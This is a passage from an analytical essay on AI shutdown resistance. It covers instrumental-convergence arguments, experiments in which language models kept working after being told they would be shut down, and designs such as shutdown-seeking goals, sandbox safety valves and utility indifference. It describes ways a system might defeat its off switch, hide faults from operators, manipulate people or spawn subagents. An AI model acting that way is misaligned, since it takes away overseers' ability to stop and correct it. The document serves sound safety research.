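Omohundro also had to explain why a machine would weigh up outcomes at all. He drew on the expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. It says that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways must behave as if it had a utility function. Inconsistent agents waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Palo Alto to San Francisco, San Francisco to Berkeley, and Berkeley to Palo Alto could drive in circles forever, burning fuel. He thought that a system able to modify itself would need clear goals to judge the modifications by, and so would need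 an explicit utility function.

This shows that inconsistency can harm a system, but not that a useful machine must get rid of all of it. Omohundro himself pointed out that people are not rational in this sense, yet they can build machines. The chess robot's reasoning requires weaker assumptions than the theorem. The system only has to compare a future in which it finishes its task with one in which it doesn't, recognise that the switch affects which one happens, and act on the comparison.

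### From one goal to almost any goal

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a system's final goal hardly affects whether it would try to preserve itself. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals would help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is one of these goals, because a system can usually do more to achieve its final goal if it keeps running. The usual short version, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, appears in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025).

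Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", a word Bostrom disliked because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, without having any urge to file them. This distinction also makes the theory easier to test, because a system that resists shutdown for instrumental reasons should stop resisting once it has nothing left to gain by running, while one attached to its own existence should continue to resist.

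Bostrom qualified this argument in two ways that people often leave out. First, the system has a reason to stay on only if its final goal extends some way into the future. Second, it may not need to preserve any particular machine. Software can move between computers or copy itself exactly, so a software agent might not resist losing one machine as long as something still pursued its present goals. An operator who unplugs one computer and meets no resistance has learned little about whether the system would resist a complete shutdown if a copy is running elsewhere.

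The phrase "a wide range of final goals" doesn't specify how wide the range is. Alexander Turner and colleagues addressed this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). They considered systems that follow the best possible plan for their reward function (a rule that scores states) in a world with a finite number of states. They proved that if one choice leads to more options than another, and the larger set contains a match for everything in the smaller one, the choice with more options is better under most reward functions. Shutting a system off reduces its options because it then stays in one state and can't reach the others.

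A small example shows where the result comes from. Suppose that switching off leads to state A, while staying on lets the system choose between B, C and D. If we assign four different scores to these states at random, A has a 25% chance of getting the highest. The other 75% of the time, the system does best by staying on. If staying on gave it ten states to choose from, the figure would be about 91%.

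"Most" here refers to all possible reward functions, but engineers do not choose reward functions at random. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for training in 2023. As Thorstad explains their result, they assume that a system learns a reward function that works perfectly in every situation it met in training, and that all the functions that pass this test are equally likely. The system then enters a new situation, where it can shut down or go to places it has never visited. For any reward function that makes shutting down the best choice, there is another that swaps the score for being off with the score for some state the system can return to again and again. If the system cares enough about the distant future, this second function makes shutting down a mistake. Neither score came up in training, so both functions are equally likely. With three such states to swap with,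 the chance that the system favours shutting down is at most one in four, and with enough states it can be as low as one likes.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that the functions are equally likely. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. This person could walk away, steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children, but having many options does not make walking away less likely, because they already know that stealing is wrong. He thinks the same holds for current AI systems, so one that has learned to honour requests to stop may also do so in an unfamiliar situation.

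He seems right that the assumption is hard to believe of any system that learns from examples. But his reply depends on the system having learned about stop requests, and a theorem can't settle that because it depends on what is in the training data. He accepts the worry that training gives systems little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and thinks that including more of both may well be worthwhile.

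### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Bostrom infers that if something would help an agent, the agent will probably pursue it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to this step in *Instrumental Divergence* (2025). Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, he writes, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. Likewise, a system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop new technology first, because that would delay the milk.

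The chess robot's calculation accounts for this by subtracting what the robot loses by disabling the switch. If that loss rises from 1 to 6, disabling the switch is worth 4, which is less than leaving it alone is worth. Whether a system resists therefore depends on particular numbers, which we can't get from a general argument.

People often reply that resisting shutdown would have smaller downsides for a superintelligent system. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides small already assumes something about what the agent wants. That is true of some downsides, since a system that minds deceiving people won't mind it less as it becomes more skilled. But using up time and computing power and risking getting caught are downsides for almost any system with a task to finish, and they do shrink as the system becomes more capable. On this point,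 Gallow's objection is weaker for a seed AI than for current systems.

Gallow also tests the thesis formally. He represents an agent's desires by assigning a number to every way the world could turn out, supposes that these numbers are random, and asks which choices the agent is likely to make. He finds that people should not give better than even odds to the agent making choices that promote its own survival. He does find that the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later.

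A system with random preferences can be as likely to turn itself off as to keep itself on. Suppose it can disable its off switch, press it or leave it alone, and that none of these uses any resources. It assigns one random value to the world in which it stays on and another to the world in which it is off. Disabling the switch gets it the first value and pressing the switch gets it the second. Leaving the switch alone could lead to either world, so its value falls between the two and is never the highest. Such a system will nearly always interfere with its switch, but half the time it will do so by turning itself off. (Thornley proved a theorem along these lines in 2024.) This is a problem for anyone who wants a shutdownable system, which must not interfere in either direction, but it does not show that most goals favour staying on.

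The bias towards later choices can favour staying on. If staying on lets the system choose among three futures and switching off leads to one, the odds are three to one in favour of staying on, as in the card example. Gallow distinguishes this from a general bias towards survival, because a system that would have nothing left to decide gains no later choices by staying on. He also doubts that more options are always worth having, since they take longer to think through and may make others resentful. Gallow's analysis and the work of Turner and colleagues are compatible on this point, because which result applies depends on how much a system could still choose to do if left on.

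Defenders of the argument can strengthen it by dropping the assumption that a system's goals are random. Companies build AI systems to do work that takes time, and a system that is off can't do it. A system trained for long projects is therefore much more likely than one with random goals to have goals that a shutdown would frustrate. Gallow calls it a fair concern that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, but he sets this aside and accepts Bostrom's assumption of random desires for the sake of argument.

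This reply works, but it turns the argument into one about particular machines and how people train them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's result in the same direction and identifies several places where the argument needs more substantive assumptions, including technical ones about how a system is built. The remaining argument applies to a system that plans far ahead to achieve a goal, knows about its off switch, and has little else in its goals that weighs against interfering with the switch.

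### A system with other things to care about

Thorstad focuses on the last of those conditions. He writes that even if AI systems do maximise something, it may be a set of goals, which may include respect for people's preferences and wellbeing. Even if staying on helps a system achieve one of these goals, it may not help it achieve the set as a whole.

If the chess robot also has the goal of respecting its operators' wishes, it might count defeating its switch as a loss of 6. Disabling the switch is then worth 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, and the robot leaves it alone. But a fixed weight can fail when the task is worth more. If the task is worth 100, disabling the switch brings 93 and leaving it alone brings 50, so the weight would have to be more than 49 to change the decision. A system that becomes more capable can expect to achieve more by staying on, so the weight that stopped the first version from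 disabling its switch may be too small for the tenth. Designers could avoid this by ranking obedience above any amount of success at the task, but they would have to train that ranking into the system correctly.

Thorstad gives another answer, using his dog as an example. The dog would rather eat something it has found in the street than leave it, but once he tells the dog to drop it, the dog would rather drop it. Similarly, a system could prefer running to not running, but prefer stopping once somebody asks. It might also treat the request as evidence. People seldom order an emergency stop without a reason, so the order should raise the system's estimate of the harm it will do by continuing.

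This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a preference for running must lead to disobedience, but it deals less well with what happens before the order. A dog that always drops things when told has a reason to eat them out of sight. Similarly, a system that prefers to keep running but always stops when asked has a reason to prevent the request, for instance by leaving a fault out of its weekly report. Thorstad's own definition rules this out where a catastrophe is at stake, so he needs the system to respect what its operators would say if they knew, which is more demanding than obeying orders as the dog does.

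Thorstad's remaining objection is that the case for existential risk needs systems that resist shutdown when their actions would lead to existential catastrophe, and showing that they resist in other situations does not establish this. A catastrophe would frustrate many final goals. For example, a system whose goal is to deliver parcels needs customers, so it has a reason to stop before it kills them all. Thorstad says the case for existential risk must therefore assume either that the system places no final value on things like human welfare or that its other goals often outweigh the prospect of catastrophe, and that writers on AI risk have not done enough to support either assumption.

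One reply is that a system powerful enough to cause human extinction might not need people for its goals. If its goal were to count the sand on Boracay, it could still do so after people were gone. A more important reply is that the system may not foresee the catastrophe. If it wrongly believes that its plan is harmless, it will respond to a shutdown order as it would on any ordinary day, so everyday resistance is quite good evidence about the dangerous case. Thorstad would answer that an emphatic warning ought to change the system's mind. That depends on whether the system trusts the people warning it more than its own forecast, and it might not if its forecasts have long been better than theirs.

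These exchanges show what to look for in actual systems: how they behave when an order to stop conflicts with a task, and how easily a clear instruction changes that behaviour. The exchanges cannot settle how likely resistance is.

### Language models and the order to stop

Thorstad treats the experiment in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, 2026) as the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. Thirteen language models worked through a list of mathematics problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a message that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

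As Thorstad reports the results, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in between 88% and 95% of runs. The researchers then tried clearer instructions:

- When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%.
- When it added that they should allow the shutdown even if it interfered with their current task, Grok 4 resisted in 67%.
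- When it said that this instruction took priority over literally any other, Grok 4 resisted in 2%.

In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied a similar set-up in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?* They strengthened the instruction and also told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by continuing to ask for the next problem. The models stopped resisting entirely. They did not resist even when told that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, which a system attached to its own existence ought to resist.

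Thorstad gives four reasons for not drawing large conclusions from the original experiment: the models were not doing anything harmful, it was a single study of a single task, the problem lay largely with Grok 4, and fuller instructions could remove the effect. The third reason applies only to runs in which the models were instructed to comply. Without that instruction, all three of the most capable models resisted in nearly every run.

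The result behind the fourth reason can be read in two ways. On one reading, the models had two conflicting instructions, guessed that the mathematics mattered more, and behaved properly once somebody told them otherwise. On the other, the result is what the chess robot argument predicts, which is that a system protects its task unless it has a second goal strong enough to make it stop. Both readings can be true. The experiments show no attachment to survival, but the argument doesn't depend on one. They also show that a sentence in a prompt can outweigh the task, at least in these models, which is better news than Omohundro had reason to expect in 2008. However, somebody has to think of that sentence in advance, and people who use these systems for ordinary work seldom write down what should happen if the work and a shutdown conflict.

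Later models do much better when they can check who is giving the order. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Fable 5 and xAI's Grok 4.6. They took records of AI agents at work, cut each one off partway, inserted a request to stop, and asked the model what it would do next. The request might be a plain order, a production emergency, a cancelled task or a warning that the budget was running out. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. With 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six kinds of request and ten cutting points, there were 63,000 tests across the seven models.

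The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. On SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, the rate was 1.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

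The team had earlier tested the same requests as plain text, with no trusted operator and no way to check a signature. They also hid 32 fake stop orders per model in files and query results that the model read while working. The right response to these was to carry on. The results on Terminal-Bench were as follows.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no check | Stopped for a fake order, no check |
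|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The last two columns show a trade-off between obeying real stop orders and ignoring fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly everyone, including people with no right to stop it, while Qwen 3.8 27B ignored every fake order and almost half of the real ones. Fable 5's resistance rate fell from 23% to zero when it could check signatures, which suggests that some of what looks like resistance is doubt about who is giving the order. A coding agent that obeyed any text telling it to stop would be easy to sabotage.

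Doubt about whether the order was genuine does not explain every failure, since 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat came after the model had verified the order's signature. A separate AI model sorted the reasons that the seven models gave. On Terminal-Bench, the models called the request suspicious in 38.6% of the failures and said the task came first in 22%. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that ordered it to stop as a reason to hurry, and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench, the models gave no justification in about half of the failures. A stated reason is weak evidence of what produced the behaviour, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge.

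The chess robot would presumably resist shutdown more near the end of a tournament, because it then needs to run only a little longer to win the whole prize. The SWE-bench results fit this loosely. Failures rose from 0.3% near the start of the recorded work to 1.2% near the end, and claims that the job was almost done also became more common. On Terminal-Bench, though, failures were most common around the middle and fell towards the end, and SWE-chat showed no clear trend. If the value of finishing affects these models' behaviour, it does not do so in any simple way.

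The two experiments are too different for the drop from Grok 4's 72% to Grok 4.6's 0.4% to show that the developers have largely solved the problem. Schlatter and colleagues let a model carry on and recorded whether it got past the shutdown, while the 2026 tests recorded what a model proposed to do next. The later tests also included a reminder that the models could check the order, which may have led some of them to take it more seriously.

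### Why a self-improving system is a different case

All of these models were pursuing goals they had just been given in a prompt. The conflict is fairly easy to resolve when the same prompt can include an instruction that stopping comes first. Biyani and colleagues point out that their tests do not show how a model would act on a misaligned goal learned during training, and that such a model might resist more. A seed AI would carry its goals from one version to the next, and a sentence in a prompt might have much less effect on them.

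The 2026 tests also measure what a model does after the shutdown order arrives, so a model that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would get a perfect score. As the dog example suggests, a capable system that preferred to keep running might find this easier than resisting the order. To test for it, researchers would have to let a system influence whether and when the order comes.

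Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge how likely each record was to be an evaluation. After the stop request, the average score was about 0.95 on SWE-bench and 0.98 on Terminal-Bench. It was 0.79 for the developers' conversations, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave records of real use. These scores do not show that the seven models recognised the tests or acted on that recognition. But in the chess robot example, a system that suspects it is being watched has a low *s* and should leave its switch alone, whatever it would do elsewhere.

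The largest gap is that none of the models could change its own design. In both of the larger experiments, the switch was part of software the researchers had written. In the 2026 tests, the researchers blocked any task commands a model proposed on the two benchmarks, and even a reply agreeing to stop did not permanently shut down a running process. A seed AI could raise its own chance of defeating the switch, reduce what it would lose by trying, and increase what it would gain by staying on. It could also alter the switch by accident while tidying code for another purpose. To test for that, researchers would have to let a system rewrite the program it runs on, including the part that receives the shutdown order, and then give the order to a later version, such as the tenth.

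## Goals that end with the system switching itself off

In the same 2008 talk, Omohundro described a machine that he had once thought would be harmless and trivial to design. It would run on one set of hardware for one year, play the world chess champion at the end, and then turn itself off. Its utility function would give a terrible score to any future in which it left that hardware or ran past the year.

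The design removes the chess robot's main reason for staying on, which is that it would lose all its future games by stopping. This machine has only one game to play. But the design ensures only that the machine will stop by itself when the year is over, not that its operators can stop it sooner. If they wanted to stop it in June, before the match, it would have the same reason to resist as the robot.

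### Doubt at the last moment

Carl Shulman, whose comments had already led Omohundro to expand his paper on AI drives, found a flaw in that promise. When the machine is about to turn itself off, it knows that its model of the world may be wrong. The champion may have been an impostor, the match may have taken place in a simulation, or space and time may work differently from how the machine thinks, so that a year has not really passed. If any of these is true, turning off would be a terrible mistake that the machine could never correct. It may therefore decide to investigate first, and Omohundro feared that it might try to use up all the resources in the universe doing so.

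Let *p* be the probability that stopping now would be a mistake, *W* the loss from stopping wrongly, and *R* the loss from running over. The machine stays on if

*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *R*.

Suppose *p* is one in a million, *W* is ten million and *R* is 1. The left side is 10 and the right side is just under 1, so the machine stays on, even though it is almost certain that its work is done. If the two losses are equal, it stops whenever *p* is below one half. A machine that had a good clock and recognised its opponent would nearly always meet that condition.

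So the objection works only if there is doubt and one mistake would be much worse than the other. Omohundro said that wrongly turning off would have great consequences, but his design was also supposed to treat running too long as terrible, and he did not say which was worse.

Designers could limit the ratio of *W* to *R*. If *W* is never more than 1,000 times *R*, the machine stops whenever *p* is below about 0.1%, so it can ignore sufficiently unlikely theories. Without a limit, a strange theory about space and time can always involve stakes high enough to outweigh its improbability. But limiting the total loss from running over creates a smaller problem, because the function cannot keep adding the same penalty for every extra hour. A machine that has already overrun by a long way therefore has little left to lose by continuing.

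The inequality also leaves out a third option, a quick check before stopping. Suppose both losses are 100 and *p* is 1%. Stopping at once has an expected loss of 1. A check that adds a loss of 0.1 and catches nine mistakes out of ten brings the expected total down to about 0.2, so the machine checks. A second such check would add 0.1 to save about 0.09, so the machine stops after the first. With equal losses, then, the machine can still have a reason to check, but it eventually stops checking as long as every check adds some loss for it. A self-improving machine might find ways to reduce that loss. And a check that adds almost no loss for the machine could still do a lot of harm to other people, for example if the machine breaks into the champion's phone to confirm who he is.

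In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) call the general pattern entrenchment. It arises when a system maximises expected utility, never gives any possible event zero probability, and gains utility only from meeting or exceeding its goal. A system that has to make at least a thousand paperclips might make a million, be 99.999% sure that it has succeeded, and still gain a little expected utility by making more. If it has to make exactly a thousand, it has no reason to make extra ones, but it can keep counting those it has made. Goldstein and Robinson think that goals with a deadline may be safer, except for a system that is unsure what time it is. The one-year machine has this uncertainty.

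Six days after the talk, the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey (2008) reported in *Steve Omohundro on AI Risks* that Omohundro had largely stopped trying to build intelligent software because he was worried about how to specify an AI's goals safely. According to McCluskey, Omohundro named Shulman's objection as one important reason for the change.

### Two attempts at a repair

Omohundro first thought of changing the utility function so that the machine gets no utility if the world is not as it believes. This sets *W* to zero. If the match was a simulation, the machine loses nothing by stopping, because it would have scored nothing.

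Omohundro then saw a problem, which he explained using the film *The Matrix*. A character can take one pill to stay in a pleasant simulation or another to see the real world, which is much less enjoyable. His machine would be comparing a model of reality that offers plenty of utility with one that offers none. It would gain nothing by learning that the second is true, and if finding out used any resources at all, it would do better to act as if the first were true. He found it disturbing that a system's preferences could affect its beliefs.

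The machine's beliefs need not change. It can think that it is 99% likely to be in the worthless world and still plan only for the other 1%, because nothing it does in the worthless world affects its score. This can make the machine run past its deadline, although Omohundro intended the repair to make it stop. Suppose its clock runs slow, and its records strongly suggest that the year ended a month ago. If a working clock is part of the world it believes in, it can score only if the clock is right, so it keeps running until the clock shows twelve months. The designers would also have to specify which beliefs count. A machine that studies the world for a year will discover that some of its original beliefs were wrong, and if every such error cancels its score, nothing it does can affect that score any longer.

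Tyler called Omohundro's analysis "sloppy". He argued that a well-built machine would not refuse to stop because of a tiny doubt, since its designers can keep the value it assigns to being off equal, at all times, to the expected utility of being on. Stopping by mistake would then lose it no expected utility, so it would have no real reason to resist. To address the *Matrix* problem, Tyler would make being off worth more than concluding that the world is an illusion. He also expected people to build systems that value real results much more than simulated ones.

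Giving on and off equal value works well for a machine that people switch off, but less well for one that has to switch itself off. If the two are worth exactly the same, the one-year machine has no more reason to stop on the last day than to carry on. Its designers have to make off worth slightly more than on once the year is over, and slightly less before then, or the machine will stop early. Its choice then depends again on whether the year is over. Tyler's method still helps, because the amounts at stake can be small and equal, so a one-in-a-million doubt will not keep the machine running. But the machine will still make any check that loses less value than those small amounts.

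The value of being off also has to match the value of staying on very closely. Suppose the machine expects a utility of 1,000,000 from staying on, and the designers' formula sets the value of being off 0.1% too low, a gap of 1,000. If the chance of a shutdown is 50%, the machine expects to gain 500 by disabling the switch, so it would do so even if the act itself lowered its utility by 1. Tyler could ignore this problem because he assumed that designers can give a system any utility function they choose. Soares and colleagues later tried to write a function that keeps the two values equal. Even exact equality would leave the problems Tyler listed, such as subagents that keep working and a machine that destroys itself to make sure it stays off.

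### Making shutdown the goal

Tyler wanted a machine that is not averse to stopping, while Goldstein and Robinson propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would get useful work from such a system by blocking its shutdown until it had done enough of what they wanted.

They suggest, for example, that people worried about a system learning to hack can lock its shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can break its codes. People worried about internet access can put the shutdown instructions on a website. People who want to keep a robot in a room can put the button outside the door. In each case, a system that gains the dangerous ability uses it to turn itself off.

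Suppose that the parcel depot's system has this goal. Shutting down at once is worth 10 to it, and shutting down this evening is worth 9. Its operators have promised to open the safe this evening if the parcels go out. If they catch it trying to crack the safe, they will make it work for another month, after which shutting down is worth only 2. If its chance of cracking the safe is *s*, then trying is worth

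10*s* + 2(1 − *s*) = 2 + 8*s*.

This is more than 9 only if *s* is above 0.875, so a system with an even chance of success delivers the parcels, while one with a 95% chance cracks the safe and turns itself off. Greater skill makes this system more likely to stop, whereas it made the chess robot more likely to defeat its switch.

Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could, for example, require the system's use of computing power to fall below some level, and train it by rewarding it for pressing a shutdown button. This is still difficult, because a system can reduce its own use of computing power by passing its work to subagents. It might also learn to value pressing the button instead of shutting down, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it.

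Goldstein and Robinson think that entrenchment would be less of a problem with the goal of shutting down than with other goals. A system that has made its thousand paperclips is still running and can doubt whether it has succeeded, but a system that has shut down can't doubt anything. Nor can a system wrongly believe that it is off, since anything that is thinking is on, a point for which they cite Descartes. The argument is sound for doubts after the attempt, but it doesn't cover doubts beforehand about whether the attempt will work or how long the shutdown will last.

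### A proof and its conditions

The computer scientist Conitzer (2026) develops the idea as a failsafe in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. In his version, the system's primary goal is to shut itself down, and its secondary goal is to be helpful. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any system with abilities that would worry people can break out of it and reach a simple, fast shutdown button just outside. The outer one is as strong as people can make it. A system with modest abilities does its work because it cannot reach the button, while a more powerful one breaks out of the inner sandbox, presses the button and stops.

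Conitzer compares this to a safety valve, which opens when the pressure reaches a certain level. People usually try to catch a dangerous system by monitoring it for suspicious behaviour, which the system may try to hide. In his design, the system instead aims to set off the alarm. Like the valve, the design also works without anyone deciding to use it. Conitzer points out that a system that stops on request is safe only if people can tell when to stop it and then do so, though they may be tempted to keep enjoying what it produces.

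Each dangerous ability needs its own way out of the inner sandbox. For internet access, people could set up a web page that shuts the system down if it visits. For manipulation, they could provide puzzles about what other people are thinking, as long as solving them is easier than manipulating the operators. The wording of the goal also matters. A system whose only goal is to press the button may find a way to press it without shutting down, while one whose only goal is to shut down may, in Conitzer's example, blow up the world. He suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down.

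He then asks what would have to be true for someone to prove that the design works. He describes a system by a list of scores, one for each of its abilities. For every dangerous list of scores *c*, he assumes that there is a lower list *a*, with a lower score for every ability, such that:

1. Any system at or above *a* can break out of the inner sandbox.
2. People will at some point test a system *b* that lies between *a* and *c*, and will finish testing it before they try anything more powerful.
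3. System *b* will immediately break out and press the button.
4. People will then stop building more powerful systems.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever builds a dangerous system, because any project that would lead to one must first run a test that ends the project. The proof takes a few lines, and Conitzer says it is meant to show how much one has to assume.

The second condition is especially hard for a seed AI to meet. Suppose a system starts with an ability of 100, can break out of the inner sandbox at 210, and becomes dangerous at 250. If each round of self-improvement adds a tenth to its ability, the eighth version has an ability of about 214 and the ninth about 236, so two versions fall between the limits. If each round doubles its ability, it jumps from 200 to 400 and no version falls between the limits. The system might still press the button at 400, since it has both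 the goal and the ability. But it could also do many other things, and the proof no longer guarantees anything. Even with slower growth, people have to test every version before it makes the next one.

The fourth condition concerns how people respond to a shutdown. A company whose system keeps shutting itself down gets no work out of it, and the easiest fix is to strengthen the inner sandbox. Conitzer worries that developers could do this repeatedly, taking larger and larger risks, until a system breaks out of the outer sandbox instead of shutting itself down. He thinks a restart would make sense only after people had studied what happened and learned enough to be comfortable continuing.

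A weaker claim is that adding the shutdown goal to other safety measures never makes things worse. Conitzer thinks even this has no general proof, because a powerful system that people release by accident might turn out to be good for them, and shutting it down would then be a loss. To prove the claim, he would have to assume that people want to stop any system whose abilities make them uncomfortable, which seems reasonable. The weaker claim has the advantage that people would not need to foresee every danger, because a system might gain an ability they had anticipated before it gained one they had missed, and shut itself down in time.

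### Threats, restarts and subagents

Soares and colleagues had already considered systems that value shutdown, and had rejected them because they would manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button. A system could do this by annoying its operators, or by frightening them into quickly turning it off.

Under Thornley's 2024 theorem, an agent that prefers being off presses its own shutdown button, which supports this worry. According to Thorstad, the theorem assumes that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects people's wishes would care about tampering. That may be true of a system with several goals, but a system whose only final goal is shutdown has no separate concern for people's wishes. It would not be shutdownable by the definition used for other systems, because it tries to bring about the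 shutdown order.

Goldstein and Robinson don't think manipulation is a serious problem, because people can let the system shut down and then change its surroundings before trying again. Suppose a system that should produce cute pictures of animals starts producing disturbing ones so that people will turn it off. For the next version, they could arrange a slow shutdown, in which the system loses computing power until it can barely do anything but is still on. Misbehaving would then be a worse way to get switched off than doing the work.

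This works well against disturbing pictures, but it is less reassuring if the system threatens to cut off a city's electricity. People can give in simply by turning the system off, which makes this threat much less bad than most. However, giving in also makes threats effective, and other systems with the same goal may infer this. A slow shutdown makes threats less effective, but it requires the operators to keep a threatening system partly running and to be sure that what remains of it cannot carry out the threat.

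People can restart the system after it switches off, which would defeat a goal of staying off but not a goal of stopping once. Suppose that the system values staying off at 100, and that it could reduce the chance of a restart by five percentage points by spending an hour wiping its backups. If it loses 1 from the delay and gains 5 from the lower chance of a restart, it wipes them. By the same reasoning, a more powerful system might act against the people who could restart it. This is a version of Shulman's objection in which the doubt is about whether the shutdown will last rather than whether the work is done.

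Goldstein and Robinson reply that a system that tried to disempower people first would give them a chance to stop it, and that simply trying to shut down would be more likely to succeed. That is a good reply as long as people are strong enough to interfere. They also suggest that systems seeking permanent shutdown may have less reason to entrench themselves than those seeking temporary shutdown, which might set up defences to protect themselves while off. But their own proposal relies on people trying again after a failure. If the system regards the next version as itself, shutting down permanently also means preventing people from trying again. A reviewer of their paper pointed out an extreme case in which a system regards all its copies as itself and tries to destroy the world to make sure none of them is running.

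If a system's goal were to shut down just once, and nothing that happened later affected its score, it would have no reason to prevent a restart. But training might not produce exactly that goal. Goldstein and Robinson mention that a system could instead learn to shut down as many times as possible, in which case having people restart it repeatedly would serve its goal.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way for training to go wrong. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, a step towards the goal has value because it leads to a later reward. If the system comes to treat such steps as rewarding in themselves, it may prefer to keep taking them. A robot trained to leave its room and press its off button could come to treat approaching the door as rewarding, and then keep walking up to the door and back instead of switching itself off.

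Subagents are a harder problem, and one that applies directly to a seed AI. If the operators promise to shut a system down once it has made enough paperclips, it may build several others to help, and these will carry on after it stops, like the depot's traffic program. Conitzer adds that a system might launch other powerful AIs before it stops, to make sure it is shut down. Under some theories of rational choice, it might also delay its own shutdown to help similar systems with theirs, because doing so would be evidence that they would do the same for it.

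Goldstein and Robinson answer that a system building a subagent faces the same risks as people building an AI. The subagent might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one in a harmful way, so the first system has a reason to make it safe, perhaps by giving it a shutdown goal too. But that reason applies only to risks that could interfere with the first system's own shutdown. If its only goal is to turn itself off, it has no reason to prevent harm its subagents might do afterwards, when people would most need them to be safe. The designers could make the goal cover the system and everything it has built, but the system would then need some way to check that all of it had stopped, and the one-year machine kept running because it was checking.

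A self-improving system could also lose the goal when it produces a successor. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a shutdown-seeking system may resist attempts to remove its goal, because without the goal it would be less likely to shut down. That could help the goal survive some rewrites. But if a mistake removes the goal from one version in a thousand, the others will shut down when they can, leaving that version to keep running and improving itself.

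Finally, people have to want to use such a system. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a system that seeks its own shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working. The obstacles are meant to prevent this, and Conitzer thinks designers can arrange them so that the system soon stops trying to escape and does its task. He worries more about a system that works well for years, until people depend on it, and then reaches the button. To avoid this, he recommends puzzles that a system either solves straight away or never solves.

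Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking systems only during development, to test whether the process is safe, and then giving other goals to the systems that people use. This avoids the loss of usefulness, but the finished systems would no longer turn themselves off when they became dangerous. The alternative is a system with no preference about whether it is switched off. Goldstein and Robinson agree that it would have no reason to manipulate anyone, but they expect it to be considerably harder to train, because it would have to value stopping and continuing exactly equally.

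## Making the system indifferent to the switch, or unsure enough to leave it alone

Soares and colleagues expected that penalising a system for tampering would fail to protect its switch. The penalties would take a large amount off the system's utility whenever it disabled the switch, deceived its operators or built a helper without a switch. They expected this to fail because a system that gains by staying on still has a reason to look for a method that the penalties don't cover. They compared the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They also thought that people shouldn't build a machine that searches for ways around its operators, even if they expect the search to fail.

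It would be better if the system had no reason to search for a way around the switch. Designers might achieve that by making sure it loses nothing when someone stops it, or by leaving it unsure whether its plan is good, so that it gains something from letting a person decide.

### Compensation for being stopped

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a scenario in which people don't know exactly what a powerful AI's goals are. They surround it with explosives and station someone at the detonator. An ordinary AI that plans to turn on them must first deal with the explosives, the detonator or the person. But an AI that values being blown up exactly as much as succeeding will probably leave all three alone, because a simpler plan is less likely to go wrong. People can then destroy it if it misbehaves.

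Nobody can set that value by hand without knowing what success is worth to the AI. Armstrong's solution is to make the utility function calculate it. Take an event *X* that may or may not happen, and group together all the possible worlds with the same history up to that point. Where *X* does not happen, utility stays as it was. Where it does,

new utility = old utility − (average if *X* happens) + (average if *X* does not happen),

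with both averages taken within the group. The two branches are now worth the same on average, and Armstrong proved that the system's decisions before *X* do not depend on how likely *X* is.

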